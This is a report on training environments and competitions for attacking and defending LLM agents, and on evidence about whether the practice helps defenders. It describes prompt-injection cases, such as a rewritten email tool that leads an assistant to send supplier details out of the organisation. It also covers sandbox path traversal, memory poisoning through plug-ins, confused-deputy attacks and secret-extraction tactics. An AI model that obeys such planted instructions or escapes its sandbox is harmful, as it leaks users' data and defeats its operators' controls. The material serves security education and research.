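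In the exercise with the rewritten email tool, the administrator asks her AI assistant to tell suppliers about payment holidays. The assistant follows the tool's altered description, collects the suppliers' details and sends them outside the organisation. Her request would look harmless in any log, and the evidence of the attack is in the tool's description and the calls the assistant makes after the request.

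FinBot still offers more practice in attack than in defence. Oakley and Modalavalasa's FinBot workshop on 21 April 2026 allotted 95 minutes to attack exercises and 25 to defence, and defence was worth 150 of the 950 points. The six exercises covered five of the ten risks on OWASP's list for AI agents, and bonus challenges covered two more. The three left out were insecure communication between agents, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

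Participants don't need an account, and they can register as a supplier under any company name. OWASP hosts the platform, but a copy of the code from late 2025 includes temporary instructions for running it locally and a warning that the main version may be unstable. OWASP's description doesn't name the model behind the agents, so a local copy may still send prompts to an outside service. An instructor should check this before relying on one.

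### ProdBot and its five upgrades

The code-hosting company GitHub released Season 4 of its Secure Code Game in April 2026. Unlike FinBot, which presents the whole company at once, the season starts with a simple assistant and adds abilities one level at a time. GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* describes the assistant, ProdBot, as a deliberately vulnerable coding helper that players talk to in a terminal. The first two seasons covered ordinary code and the third covered LLMs.

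The player's goal throughout is to get ProdBot to show her the contents of password.txt, which it should never expose. Because this goal doesn't change, it is easy to see how each new ability affects the risk.

At level 1, ProdBot turns plain English into shell commands and runs them in a *sandbox*, an area it is not supposed to leave. Shell commands can reach much of a computer, so containment depends on how well the sandbox recognises commands that would reach outside it. Adversa AI's *Solving GitHub's Secure Code game with an AI red teaming agent* classifies the weakness as *path traversal*, reaching a forbidden file by moving through the folder structure.

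Level 2 lets ProdBot browse a simulated web of news, finance, sports and shopping sites. This exposes the model to indirect prompt injection, because text written by strangers can enter its context.

At level 3, ProdBot connects to outside tool servers for stock quotes, web browsing and cloud backup. Each tool has a description, but the description doesn't limit what the tool can reach. The danger is that a tool may have more access than its job requires.

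Level 4 adds *skills*, which are plug-ins approved by the fictional organisation, and a memory that lasts between sessions. Someone may have approved a plug-in's purpose without checking everything it writes. A harmful entry that the plug-in writes to memory can influence ProdBot's decisions long after the plug-in has finished.

By level 5, ProdBot coordinates six specialised agents, along with three tool servers and three skills. The player tests the platform's claim that all the agents are sandboxed and all the data is verified. Adversa AI calls the weakness a confused deputy, in which one agent passes untrusted material to another with greater privileges.

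GitHub estimates the season takes about two hours and says players need no experience of coding or AI. It runs in Codespaces, GitHub's online development machines, which are free for up to 60 hours a month. GitHub Security Lab's *Secure Code Game* says companies may use the game internally. GitPedia's *Secure code game*, a mirror of the project's documentation, lists the code under the MIT licence, so a training team can also adapt it.

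On 17 July 2026, Adversa AI, which sells automated attack testing, reported that its own attacking agent had cleared all five levels of ProdBot without human help. The company was demonstrating its product on a deliberately vulnerable game, and it says the result doesn't measure any model's robustness. Still, the result means that instructors can't treat a captured ProdBot flag as proof that a person captured it.

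During the run, Adversa AI's agent completed the web level without planting anything on a web page, which exposed a weakness in the scoring. A human player could also pass the level without trying the indirect injection it is meant to teach.

A content filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected one of the agent's blunter attempts before it reached ProdBot's model. Players can't inspect or configure this filter, so a change to it could make the game harder or easier even if the game's code stayed the same. Season 4 also depended on GitHub Models to call its model, and GitHub (2026) scheduled that service for full retirement on 30 July 2026, thirteen days after Adversa AI's article was published.

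### Targets on the learner's own machine

Damn Vulnerable AI Agent (DVAA) is modelled on Damn Vulnerable Web Application and runs on the learner's own computer. OpenA2A's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent* lists 19 agents and 22 challenges worth 5,900 points in total. One agent, LegacyBot, has every weakness enabled. Learners can try the same attack text on SecureBot, a hardened version, to compare the results. In OpenA2A's own test of seven attack texts, six worked against LegacyBot, one against HelperBot and none against SecureBot.

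DVAA uses a simulated language model by default, so it needs no model provider. This makes it cheap and easy to run, but gives the learner little practice with the varying answers of a real model. The multi-step attacks show only fixed stages until the learner enters an OpenAI or Anthropic key. With a key, the responses are live, but that part of the environment becomes vendor-hosted.

One demonstration, particularly useful for defenders, compares two agents that run the same code, RAGBot and RAGBot-AIM. The same planted text makes both try to send data to an outside address, but RAGBot-AIM has a list of permitted actions, which ordinary software enforces whenever the agent calls a tool. Sending data out isn't on the list, so the attempt fails even though the injection worked. The demonstration applies David C's advice to put the protection outside the model, and a class can watch it in a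 few minutes.

The enforcing software, AIM, is OpenA2A's own, and DVAA points learners to several other OpenA2A tools. But OpenA2A claims only that AIM blocked one particular outbound action in the demonstration, and says the protected agent can still leak text in chat.

DVAA seems to have a small audience. The npm package registry lists one maintainer and 21 downloads a week, although the download count excludes people who install it with Docker. If the maintainer stopped work, there might be nobody to update the attacks, but a copy that uses the simulated model should keep running.

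Basileak, which OWASP maintains, runs a real model on the learner's own machine. It is a secret-keeping chatbot much like Gandalf, with fake secrets in a "vault". The included model is based on Falcon 7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. Each of the six stages isolates one technique, starting with plain refusal and going on to claims of authority, supposed debug modes and extracting the secret in sequence. A model this small is probably a poor guide to how the strongest commercial models behave, but nobody else can change or withdraw the learner's copy.

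### Competitions, courses and ranges

The security company CrowdStrike scheduled its *Agents of Chaos* (2026) competition for 31 August to 29 September 2026. Players take the role of an undercover operative in an organisation that is preparing an attack with AI agents. They manipulate the agents through direct and indirect injection and by tampering with their tools. The game has three acts, with prizes of $10,000, $20,000 and $70,000 that go only to the top scorer in each act.

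The score depends partly on efficiency, which rewards players for succeeding in few attempts. An attack that succeeds this way leaves fewer failed tool calls in the log than one with unlimited retries, so the practice could make defenders slower to assume that a log with few failed calls means no attack took place.

CrowdStrike claims that anyone who can type can play its game, and that the hardest levels will challenge the world's best attackers. Both claims come from an announcement that also promotes the company's category of security product for AI agents. CrowdStrike promised to keep the game available on demand after the competition, which would matter more to most training programmes than the prize money.

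*SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an eight-hour commercial course that the security company SpecterOps announced with OpenAI on 15 October 2026. It covers how LLMs and agents work, how people attack them, and how security teams can use AI. The attacks include prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, which trick a model into breaking its safety rules. Participants get 30 days of access to the material and a separate 30 days of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

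SpecterOps says the hands-on labs give practitioners the foundation to evaluate these systems critically. The announcement includes no results from learners to support this, and no price. One of the three areas is about using AI rather than attacking it, so a buyer mainly interested in attack practice may want to ask how much of the eight hours that area takes up.

Cloud Range's AI Validation Range, announced in February 2026, lets customers bring their own models and agents into an isolated copy of a working network and subject them to simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range*. Customers can also train AI agents there to attack or defend. Debbie Gordon, the company's chief executive, says customers can compare agents with human defenders on the same scenarios. Most of the advertised uses test or train the AI, so a customer who wants to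 train people should check that the scenarios let trainees attack an AI system themselves. Cloud Range's announcement gives no price either.

### How the environments compare

The last column of the table shows when each environment was last reported in use or, if there is no dated report, when it was launched or announced. An environment with an old date may still be open, but an instructor should try it before putting it on a timetable.

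| Environment | Operator | Where it runs | Whose model it calls | Attack or defence | Cost | Last date found working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Lakera | Lakera's website | OpenAI's GPT, as of 2023 | Attack | Free | 23 June 2026 |
| Agent 0DIN | Mozilla's 0DIN team | 0DIN's website | Not named | Attack | No charge mentioned | 23 December 2025 (launch) |
| Agent Breaker | Lakera | Lakera's website | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Mistral | Attack | Free | 20 August 2025 (launch) |
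| FinBot | OWASP | OWASP's website; code available to run locally | Not named | Both, mostly attack | No charge mentioned; no account needed | 21 April 2026 |
| Secure Code Game, Season 4 | GitHub | GitHub Codespaces | Model served by GitHub Models, since retired | Attack | Free within 60 Codespaces hours a month | 17 July 2026 |
| Damn Vulnerable AI Agent | OpenA2A | Learner's machine | Simulated by default; OpenAI or Anthropic with a key | Mostly attack, with defended agents for comparison | Free; model use through a key costs extra | 13 April 2026 (maker's audit of its scenarios) |
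| Basileak | OWASP | Learner's machine | Its own, based on Falcon 7B | Attack | Free | No dated account |
| Agents of Chaos | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike's website | Not named | Attack | Free | 31 August 2026 (launch) |
| LLM Tradecraft course | SpecterOps, with OpenAI | SpecterOps's training platform | OpenAI | Both | Price not announced | 15 October 2026 (announcement) |
| AI Validation Range | Cloud Range | Cloud Range's virtual range | Customer's own | Both, mainly for testing AI | Price not announced | February 2026 (announcement) |

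## How do people practise defending in them?

A defence exercise has to score legitimate work as well as blocked attacks. Counting only blocked attacks would reward a trainee for making the wholesaler's assistant refuse every request. Nobody could then trick the assistant into paying a false invoice or revealing the discount code, but it wouldn't pay honest suppliers either. Exercises usually score legitimate work with a *utility test*, a set of ordinary requests that the defended target must still handle correctly.

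### Putting a number on the trade-off

*Gandalf the Red*, Lakera's research paper on its password game, sets out a formal threat model with three parties: a developer who adds a defence to an application, attackers who try to get past it, and users who want the application to do its job. Attackers and users both work in *sessions*, in which each reply can influence the next message. Because an attacker learns from every refusal, testing a defence against a fixed list of old attacks will make it look stronger than it is.

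The paper measures security by the *attacker failure rate*, the share of attacker sessions in which no attack gets through. It measures utility by the *session completion rate*, the share of user sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. Both measures are strict because a single successful attack or blocked message counts against the whole session. For example, if a filter has an independent 2% chance of wrongly blocking each honest message, a user who sends ten messages has only about an 82% chance of finishing without a block.

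The developer's overall score is a weighted average:

*V*(*D*) = (1 − λ) *Q*(*D*) + λ *R*(*D*)

Here *Q* is security, *R* is utility, and λ is the weight the developer gives to utility, from 0 to 1. A target that refuses everything has *Q* = 1 and *R* = 0, so it scores 1 − λ. With equal weights, a defence that stops 80% of attackers and lets 90% of users finish scores 0.85, against 0.5 for the target that refuses everything. If λ is only 0.1, the target that refuses everything scores higher, 0.9 against 0.81, and it stays ahead until λ reaches about 0.18. An instructor who cares mainly about security should probably set a minimum for utility and rank only the defences that reach it.

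To collect attack data, Lakera ran a randomised version of its game from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and gathered 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. It randomly gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: open-ended chat, chat about a narrow topic, or summarising. It also shuffled the order of three defences: a check for certain words, a second model that looked for malicious behaviour, and a long, strict system prompt. With a fixed order, only players who had beaten the earlier defences would have reached the later ones, which would have made the comparison unfair.

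Lakera had no real users to test, so it used 1,000 general chat prompts and 60 handwritten requests that were legitimate but looked suspicious. For most defences, the utility score depended heavily on which of the two sets was used. A utility test for the wholesaler should therefore include honest suppliers who mention approvals and discounts, because an overly strict defence will turn them away.

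The paper's main finding about utility is that a defence can make a model less useful without making it refuse requests. Lakera compared a model's answers with and without a defensive system prompt. A strict prompt made answers considerably shorter and changed their content, and even a brief one had a small effect. All these answers count as successes in the session completion rate, and any utility test that checks only for refusals would miss the change. Length is a crude measure, though, since a shorter answer can be a better one.

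The data also support combining defences. When Lakera sent the last prompt of each session to all three, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three, so each defence caught attacks that another missed. Blocking a message whenever any defence flags it is safer, but honest users then face the false alarms of all three. Lakera also simulated ending a session after three blocked messages. With the combined defence, this stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the separate checks had caught. It would hinder an attacker much less if they could open a new session.

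### Tensor Trust, where every player owns a bank account

Gandalf's players attack defences that Lakera built. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players write their own defences. Each player has an account at a simulated bank, and a language model controls access to it.

A player protects her account with an opening instruction, an access code and a closing instruction. To let the owner in, the game places the code between the two instructions and sends all three to the model, which should reply "access granted". An attacker's text goes in the same place as the code. The attacker can't see the instructions or the code, so he has to make the model reveal the code or grant access without it.

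The game accepts a defence only after the model has granted access to someone using the correct code. Toyer and colleagues included the code as a small test of utility. Without it, a player could win by making the model refuse everybody, whereas a real application has to keep processing input.

An attack succeeds only if the model's whole reply is "access granted", regardless of capitals and surrounding punctuation, so it fails if the model grants access but adds a sentence about using it responsibly.

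In the game described by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) in *What Victims Take Away*, defenders can add a closing instruction, which lets them address the model after the attacker has finished. A successful attacker takes 10% of the defender's balance if the defence has a closing instruction and 5% if it doesn't, and the account then locks for up to an hour. A failed attack earns the defender a small amount. Leaving that reward aside, a closing instruction is worth adding only if it at least halves the rate at which attacks succeed. Across the game, 7.9% of attacks on other players succeeded.

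To stop the leaders from robbing beginners, the designers also sorted players into three ranks by balance. Anyone who attacked a lower-ranked account had to obey a restriction, such as writing without vowels.

For a defender, the most useful feature is the attack history. It lists every attack on her account, with the attacker's name, the time, the result and the money that changed hands. She can open each entry to read the full attack and the model's reply. After changing her defence, she can test it with an attack that beat the old one. Toyer and colleagues expected players to reuse these attacks on others' accounts as well, and Chen and colleagues found that some did.

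Tensor Trust's utility test has only one input, so a defence passes if it accepts that string and rejects everything else. This suits a password gate but is little use for judging an assistant that has to answer suppliers' questions. Results also depend on the model. In Toyer and colleagues' later tests, the smallest Llama 2 model resisted 66% of attempts to gain access without the code, but accepted the rightful code for only 19% of the defences. GPT-4 resisted 84% of attempts and accepted the code for 82% of the defences. All these models are now old, but the Llama result shows why an instructor should never report a block rate without also reporting how often legitimate input is accepted.

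### Two contests where defenders write code

SecDim, a company that teaches secure programming, lets players change the program around the model. According to its *AI Wargame User Guide*, each player starts with an identical chatbot that has a secret in its system instructions and no defences. The player edits the source code in her browser, runs a set of usability tests and publishes the result. SecDim's server replaces any tests she has altered with its own, so she can't pass by weakening them.

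The defender's chatbot then joins a page where players attack each other's chatbots and everyone can read the source code. She can't change her defence unless an opponent extracts her secret. If that happens, she leaves the battle until she publishes a repair, and she can read the attacker's code for ideas.

The guide's sample fix is a list of stop words, such as "secret", that cut off the chatbot's reply when they appear in it. The fix takes one line of code, but it would also cut off a harmless answer about trade secrets.

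SecDim's *Eight Defensive Techniques to Secure LLM Apps Against Prompt Injection* (2024) lists more elaborate defences that players have tried: stricter instructions, permitted topics, fake secrets, tags around the user's message, a reminder after the message, output filters, stop words, and a second model call to check the reply. Players preferred stricter instructions. SecDim's *Summary of Hacking LLM Workshop at Code Europe 2025* reports that the most common defence at that later workshop was a fake secret for the chatbot to give away. An opponent who can read the source code can see that the secret is fake.

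Hayati reports in *LLM Security Is Broken* that players in the original experiment broke every target at least once. Hayati founded SecDim, which sells training in this area, but other organisers got the same result.

A contest held for the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) had separate phases for defence and attack. Each defence had to protect a six-character secret in a chatbot's system prompt (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). A team could write extra instructions, a Python program to filter the chatbot's output, and a prompt for a second model that also filtered it. Each part could be up to 512 characters long.

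In the attack phase, teams could practise freely on each defence while it held random secrets. They then attacked a version with a fixed secret, where they lost points for every extra chat. A defence started with a value of 1 and lost 15% of its remaining value each time another team broke it, so after five breaches it was worth about 0.44.

The utility test used questions from two public benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of advanced reasoning. Teams could check their defences on a practice sample, but the organisers used a somewhat different sample for the real test, so memorising answers wouldn't help. The organisers also chatted with the defended models and could disqualify one for giving very short answers or going silent after a few questions. This manual check can catch the kind of loss of usefulness that *Gandalf the Red* found in answers that weren't refusals.

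In one contest with 163 registered teams, only 44 of the 72 submitted defences qualified, even though the organisers had set what they considered lenient thresholds. The contest produced 137,063 attack chats. Attackers extracted a secret in only 4% of them but broke all 44 defences at least once, so the 4% figure alone could make a defence look stronger than it was.

The winning defenders relied on fake secrets and on filters that changed the capitalisation of the output, which mattered because attackers had to submit the secret with the right capitals. Attackers responded by getting the model to describe each character. Some filters helped attackers by making the chatbot answer differently when its output contained the real secret, so an attacker could confirm a guess without using one of her ten official attempts.

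SaTML makes it easy to compare defences because every attacker faces the same frozen version of each one. But trainees can't practise repairing a defence after a breach, which is much of a defender's job. SecDim's wargame is better practice for that. *AI Wargame at Black Hat Asia 2026* advertised a round in Singapore from 21 to 24 April 2026, with points for fixing vulnerabilities as well as for hacking other players.

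### Breaking and repairing the same program

Players can practise without an opponent in Season 3 of the Secure Code Game, which came before the ProdBot season. GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* describes six challenges in which the player makes a model reveal a secret, then changes the code and system message to stop that attack. The program must still do its original job after these changes.

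Each challenge focuses on a different defensive technique, and later challenges build on earlier ones. Players write system prompts that set the model's role, limits and output format. They filter the user's text before it reaches the model, and check the model's output against fixed rules before anyone sees it. They also practise self-verification, in which the model checks its own answer, though an attack that worked on the answer may also work on the check.

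Players could switch between models, which is a quick way to find out whether a repair works only on the model it was written for. GitHub left the model service's default safeguards on for realism. A player may therefore credit her repair with stopping an attack that the service blocked. She can check by running the attack on the unrepaired program again. (The season used GitHub Models, the service GitHub has since retired.)

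A player who fixes only the weakness she exploited herself may miss attacks she didn't think of. In Tensor Trust and SecDim's game, other players find those attacks.

| Exercise | What the defender can change | Check on legitimate work | Attackers | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust | Instructions before and after the input | The rightful code must work | Other players | Account loses money and locks for up to an hour |
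| SecDim's AI Wargame | Added instructions and program code | Usability tests | Other players, who can read the code | Owner must publish a repair to return |
| SaTML 2024 | Instructions, a Python filter and a second-model filter | Benchmark questions and manual inspection | Other teams | Defence loses value, with no chance of repair |
| Secure Code Game, Season 3 | System message and program code | Program must keep working | The player herself | Player repairs the program |

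### The layers these exercises leave out

Developers can protect an agent by changing its instructions, filtering its input and output, limiting what its tools may do, or requiring a person to approve certain actions. They can also separate trusted from untrusted data, so that text from strangers can't direct the model that chooses the agent's actions.

All four exercises let trainees practise defending with instructions, and all except Tensor Trust also let them use filters. But trainees are always defending a secret or a fixed phrase, so they can't practise restricting a payment tool or referring a payment to a manager.

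The exercises don't let players truly separate instructions from untrusted text. Tensor Trust's players often put markers around the attacker's text, and some of SecDim's players used tags, but the model still read everything as one sequence. Toyer and colleagues also varied which parts of the prompt they labelled as system or user messages, and found that it made little difference. Real separation needs software that controls where untrusted text can go. For example, a model with no tools could read an invoice and enter the order number and amount in a form with fixed fields. The agent that handles payments would see only the form. An attacker might still get a false amount into the form, but couldn't add a paragraph of instructions.

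FinBot and Damn Vulnerable AI Agent come closer to teaching tool permissions, but FinBot's checking service doesn't stop the payment, and Damn Vulnerable AI Agent provides an agent that is already protected.

Critics can fairly say that most defence practice rewards rewording the prompt, although, as David C argues, the dependable protection is outside the model. The contest rules support this criticism. SecDim forbids players to remove the secret from the system instructions, and SaTML forbade any defence that put the secret completely out of the model's reach. Like Gandalf, both rule out the best repair.

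SaTML's results are also evidence against relying on filters. The defenders knew which six characters to protect and still failed. Debenedetti and colleagues expect defence to be harder when the protected information is longer or less clearly defined, such as everything an assistant knows about its other customers.

The wording of the system prompt still matters, because permissions don't stop an agent from doing harm within them. An assistant authorised to pay small invoices can pay a false one for 900 euros, and it can give a supplier bad advice without calling any tool. Better wording can make such failures somewhat less common, and it takes almost no effort. In Lakera's experiment, players facing GPT-3.5 solved an average of 1.95 levels when it was a general chatbot and 1.81 when its system prompt confined it to particular topics. With GPT-4o-mini, the average fell from 1.50 to 1.12.

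Trainees can also learn from losing. A trainee who watches strangers beat five carefully written prompts in an afternoon has good reason to look for protection outside the model. But the leaderboard rewards her for writing a better prompt instead. The critics seem right about what these exercises train, and a course that uses them should also have trainees repair at least one agent that has tools.

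### Repairing the wholesaler's payment agent

The fictional wholesaler can be used for that exercise. Its payment tool accepts any bank account and amount the model gives it, and the rule about 1,000 euros exists only in the system prompt. The results below are invented, but a class could run the same procedure.

Before changing anything, the trainee writes two tests. The utility test has 50 honest cases: 30 invoices under 1,000 euros that the assistant should pay, 12 larger ones that it should send to a manager, and 8 questions about payment dates. Several of the invoices mention approvals or discounts, because real invoices do.

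In the attack test, she runs each of five hostile invoices 20 times. Three falsely state that a manager has approved a large payment. Another looks like a genuine supplier's invoice but gives a different bank account. The last is for 900 euros of goods nobody ordered. An attack succeeds if the ledger shows a payment above the limit without a manager's approval, a payment to the wrong account, or a payment for goods the wholesaler never ordered.

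The original assistant handles 48 of the 50 honest cases correctly and gives wrong answers about payment dates in the other two. It loses money in 34 of the 100 attack runs.

She first tightens the system prompt, instructing the assistant to reject any invoice that contains instructions or a claim of prior approval. Successful attacks fall to 9. But the assistant now also rejects seven legitimate invoices that name the manager who placed the order, so the utility score falls to 41.

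She restores the original prompt and changes the payment tool instead. The model can now supply only an order number and an amount. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the supplier who sent the invoice, that nobody has paid it already, and that the amount is no higher than the order's total. The software takes the bank account from the supplier register, which the agent can't edit. If the amount is under 1,000 euros and everything matches, the software pays. Otherwise it puts the invoice in a manager's queue.

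The manager approves payments through her own login, and the agent has no tool for recording an approval. Her screen shows the original order and the registered bank account alongside the invoice. If it showed only the agent's summary, that summary could repeat the attacker's false claim, and she might approve the payment.

None of the 100 attacks now extracts any money. In the log, the assistant still tries to pay the 9,000 euros about as often as before, so the injection still works on the model, but the software now blocks the payment. The trainee can also test the software directly, without relying on repeated runs, by calling the payment tool with 999.99 euros and 1,000.01 euros, with another supplier's order, and with an order the wholesaler has already paid.

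The utility score has dropped from 48 to 46 because the software sent the manager two genuine invoices that the assistant used to pay at once. Both include a delivery charge of about 15 euros that wasn't in the order. The trainee allows invoices to exceed the order by up to 20 euros, and the score returns to 48.

| Version | Successful attacks, out of 100 | Honest cases handled correctly, out of 50 | Combined score with equal weights |
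|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 48 | 0.81 |
| Stricter prompt | 9 | 41 | 0.87 |
| Restricted payment tool | 0 | 46 | 0.96 |
| Restricted tool with 20-euro allowance | 0 | 48 | 0.98 |

The last column applies Lakera's formula with λ = 0.5, treating each run as a separate session. The stricter prompt is an improvement by that measure even though it turns away seven honest suppliers, so the trainee should also report the two scores separately.

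The last row's perfect security score also needs correcting. A dishonest supplier can now add 20 euros to every genuine order under the limit, and none of the five hostile invoices tests for this. The trainee should add a sixth invoice that does, and let the wholesaler decide whether to risk losing up to 20 euros an order or have a manager check every delivery charge.

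## Does the practice make people better defenders?

Practice seems to get people to fix a weakness that an attacker has just shown them. It's unclear whether it makes them better at defending a different system against an attack they haven't seen, because hardly anyone has tested this.

Most of the direct evidence comes from Tensor Trust, the game in which players write prompts to guard their simulated bank accounts and attack each other's accounts. The game recorded every attack and, from 24 July 2023, every defence that players saved. Chen and colleagues used these records to find out what players did after someone broke into their accounts, and whether it helped.

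### What players did after a breach

The records cover 563,349 attacks between 17 June 2023 and 17 February 2024. Players aimed 415,644 of these at each other and ran the rest as tests, either against their own defences or in a practice area.

Players often reword an attack instead of copying it exactly, so Chen and colleagues sorted the texts into *families* of near-copies. They cut each text into overlapping strings of five characters. A text joined a family if at least 60% of the distinct strings found in either it or the family's first text appeared in both. To check the method, a research assistant who didn't know the study's questions compared 130 pairs of texts, with both texts in each pair drawn from the same family, and judged that the two texts used the same technique in 98% of the pairs.

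In this analysis, a breach is the first time a family of attacks makes a player's model grant access. There were 12,531 breaches, affecting 3,316 players. Many of the accounts were nearly abandoned, and owners were active in the game in the week after only 27% of breaches. When owners were active, they put a changed defence in place within the week in 78% of cases, and within the first hour in 32%.

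In 91% of the changes the owner rewrote the instructions, and in most of the others she switched to a different model. In 42% of the cases where the owner came back, she also ran an attack from the same family against her own defence, more often after changing the defence than before.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. A given player was only 3.3 percentage points more likely to change their defence in the day after a breach than in the day after a failed attack, so active players apparently revise their defences often, whether or not they have just lost money.

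The changed defences resisted later attacks better. The table combines all the later attacks in the 2,688 cases where a player changed her defence within a week of a breach.

| Later attacks | Success rate before the change | Success rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, against the breached player | 52% | 22% |
| Same family, against other players over the same periods | 25% | 26% |
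| Exact text that caused the breach, against the breached player | 86% | 36% |

The second row is included because an attack can become less effective for reasons unrelated to the defender, such as the company behind the model updating it. An update would have made the attack less successful against everyone, which didn't happen.

These totals still mix different breaches, since some players faced the family again only before their change and others only after it. Chen and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison, using the 203 breaches where the family attacked both the breached player and other players, both before and after the change. They calculated

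(player's rate after − player's rate before) − (others' rate after − others' rate before).

The result was −24.5 percentage points (95% interval −36.2 to −13.3), meaning that attacks from the family that had beaten a player became much less successful against her than the general trend would explain.

### How much of the improvement is skill?

The practice may not make people much better defenders. After the breached players repaired their defences, the same family of attacks succeeded against them 22% of the time, compared with 26% against everyone else. The repairs brought these players back to roughly the average.

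That is close to what would have happened if they had learned nothing. A breach selects a defence that is weak against one particular attack family. If the owner replaced that defence with one from another player chosen at random, the family would beat the new defence about 26% of the time, and the records would show nearly the same improvement. Subtracting the trend for other players doesn't solve this problem, because those players weren't selected for having just lost to that family.

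Many players read the attack, changed the defence and tested it, so some of them probably understood what had gone wrong. But the success rates can't distinguish them from players who tried something different and succeeded by luck. Chen and colleagues suggest testing revised defences against a fixed set of attacks, which would measure the repairs directly and wouldn't depend on which attackers came back.

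The improvement also shrinks as the attacks become less like the original. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with stricter and looser definitions of a family. Attacks became 47.4 points less successful when the text was identical, 37.8 points for very close copies, 24.5 under the main definition and 16.5 under a looser one. Each figure comes from a somewhat different set of breaches, so the pattern isn't conclusive, but it is what one would expect if players were mostly blocking the particular attack they faced. The study gives no figure for unrelated attacks, so a player could have fixed one weakness and created another without affecting any of these results.

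The new defences failed 36% of the time, even against the exact text that had beaten the earlier ones. Their quality probably varied widely, with some solid and others nearly useless.

The 203 breaches are also an unrepresentative sample. They make up 1.6% of the total and come from unusually active players, who had typically made 443 earlier attacks, compared with 295 for all players who changed a defence after a breach. They also took a median of 16.8 hours to make their repairs, compared with 2.9. Five families of attacks account for 45% of the weight in the estimate, but leaving out any one of them gives a result between 22.1 and 29.5 points.

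The game itself also has limits. The players were volunteers with an interest in AI, the money wasn't real, and the three language models dated from 2023. Players chose when to change a defence, so the study is observational. They could repair an account only by changing the prompt, the access code or the model, so the results don't cover protections in ordinary software.

### The objection that practice trains attackers

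The page that helped players repair their accounts also showed them the full text of each attack. Among players who came back within a week of a breach, 45% used an attack from the same family as the one that breached them against somebody else within that week.

To test whether players were copying attacks they had received or using attacks that were popular at the time, Chen and colleagues compared each attack a player received with up to five that the player hadn't. Other players had sent these comparison attacks in the previous 24 hours to people with a similar balance and the same model. Within a week, players used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them and 0.03% of the comparison attacks.

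Players were selective about which attacks they copied, preferring those that had taken money. They reused 0.72% of attacks that had plainly failed. They reused only 1.0% of near-misses, where the model's reply began with "access granted" but carried on and so didn't count, even though a reader who saw only the replies took most of them for successes. Most of the reuse of successful attacks happened within a day.

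Attacks that copied a text the player had already received succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that nobody had tried before. These copies made up 8.9% of the attacks Chen and colleagues could trace, but 23.2% of the break-ins.

Critics who say that these environments train attackers have a point. Anyone who practises breaking an assistant learns how to break assistants, and showing defenders a working attack gives them a copy of it.

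But the copying came overwhelmingly from people who were already attacking. Chen and colleagues found that players who hadn't attacked anyone in the previous week reused successful attacks 0.4 percentage points more often than failed ones, while the gap was 17.4 points for those who had made at least 50 attacks. Players were also no more likely to attack somebody after a successful attack on them than after a failed one. Of the 3,244 players who ever attacked others, only six began with a text they had received.

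This is only somewhat reassuring, because everyone in the data had chosen to play a game that rewards attacks, and nearly all the attackers had started before anyone attacked them. The records can't show how a software developer who had never thought of attacking anything would behave after a two-day course. Chen and colleagues also cite research on young people who got into criminal hacking through gaming communities, which is a different route from copying an attack out of a log. However, working attacks are easy to find without a course, as the walkthroughs for Agent Breaker show, and writing one takes little more than patience and ordinary language.

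The objection has more force against exercises that stop at the attack than against those that go on to a repair.

Chen and colleagues propose several ways to keep the repairs while reducing the copying. A tool could describe the technique and name the instruction it defeated, without printing the whole attack. It could also withhold the text until the defender has changed her defence, much as security researchers often withhold the details of a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. Or it could let her run the attack against her new defence without letting her copy it. At the wholesaler, an instructor might tell the trainee that the invoice contained a false claim of prior approval, and give her a button to resubmit it.

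Less detail could make repairs slower or worse. Chen and colleagues present these ideas as hypotheses and suggest randomly assigning defenders to see the full text, a summary, or the text after a delay, then measuring both repair and reuse.

### What classroom studies have measured

Testing whether a game makes people better defenders requires a comparison group, because the game's records can't show how the same people would have defended without it. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of prompt-injection training. The classroom studies mostly describe a course or report how students felt about it.

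Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, tested two CTF challenges with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, using small text classifiers rather than LLMs as targets. In the first challenge, students typed in sentences until a program could recognise six categories of product with at least 80% confidence. The second involved *data poisoning*, an attack on what a model learns. Students had to feed misleading examples to a bakery's ordering chatbot until it mistook a particular cookie for something else.

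Twelve students solved the first challenge, which did not involve attacking anyone else's model, but none solved the second. Each challenge had a 15-minute limit, which about half the students still considered long enough for the second.

The survey results look better. After the session, more students agreed that CTFs are a good way to learn about machine learning, and more rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated, though students became slightly less keen on CTFs for learning security in general. Kakkad and colleagues fairly conclude from this survey of attitudes that CTFs engage students' interest in these threats. But the students were already security or CTF enthusiasts, there was no comparison group, and neither challenge required them to defend anything. A school that looked only at the survey might have counted the session a success, even though no student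 could carry out the attack.

Other courses have the same gap. Feng and Baker-Robinson taught theirs twice at Portland State University in 2024. Their students attack an agent that can run any command on a database, then work with a safer version that can look up only one kind of record and accepts only letters and digits as a username. This is good teaching because it puts the protection in ordinary software. Feng and Baker-Robinson say that students gain a deeper awareness of LLM security by breaking vulnerable applications, but they report no test results to support this.

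*Words As Weapons* (Reddy, 2026) describes a guided tutorial that pairs each attack with a defence. One exercise uses planted text to change a database and another uses it to steal data. Attendees take home the code and a method for evaluating defences, but the description mentions no evaluation of the attendees. *Prompt Override*, a research game in which the player is a novice hacker with an LLM as a partner, teaches prompt injection and explores how players see LLMs, which is a separate question from whether players can defend them.

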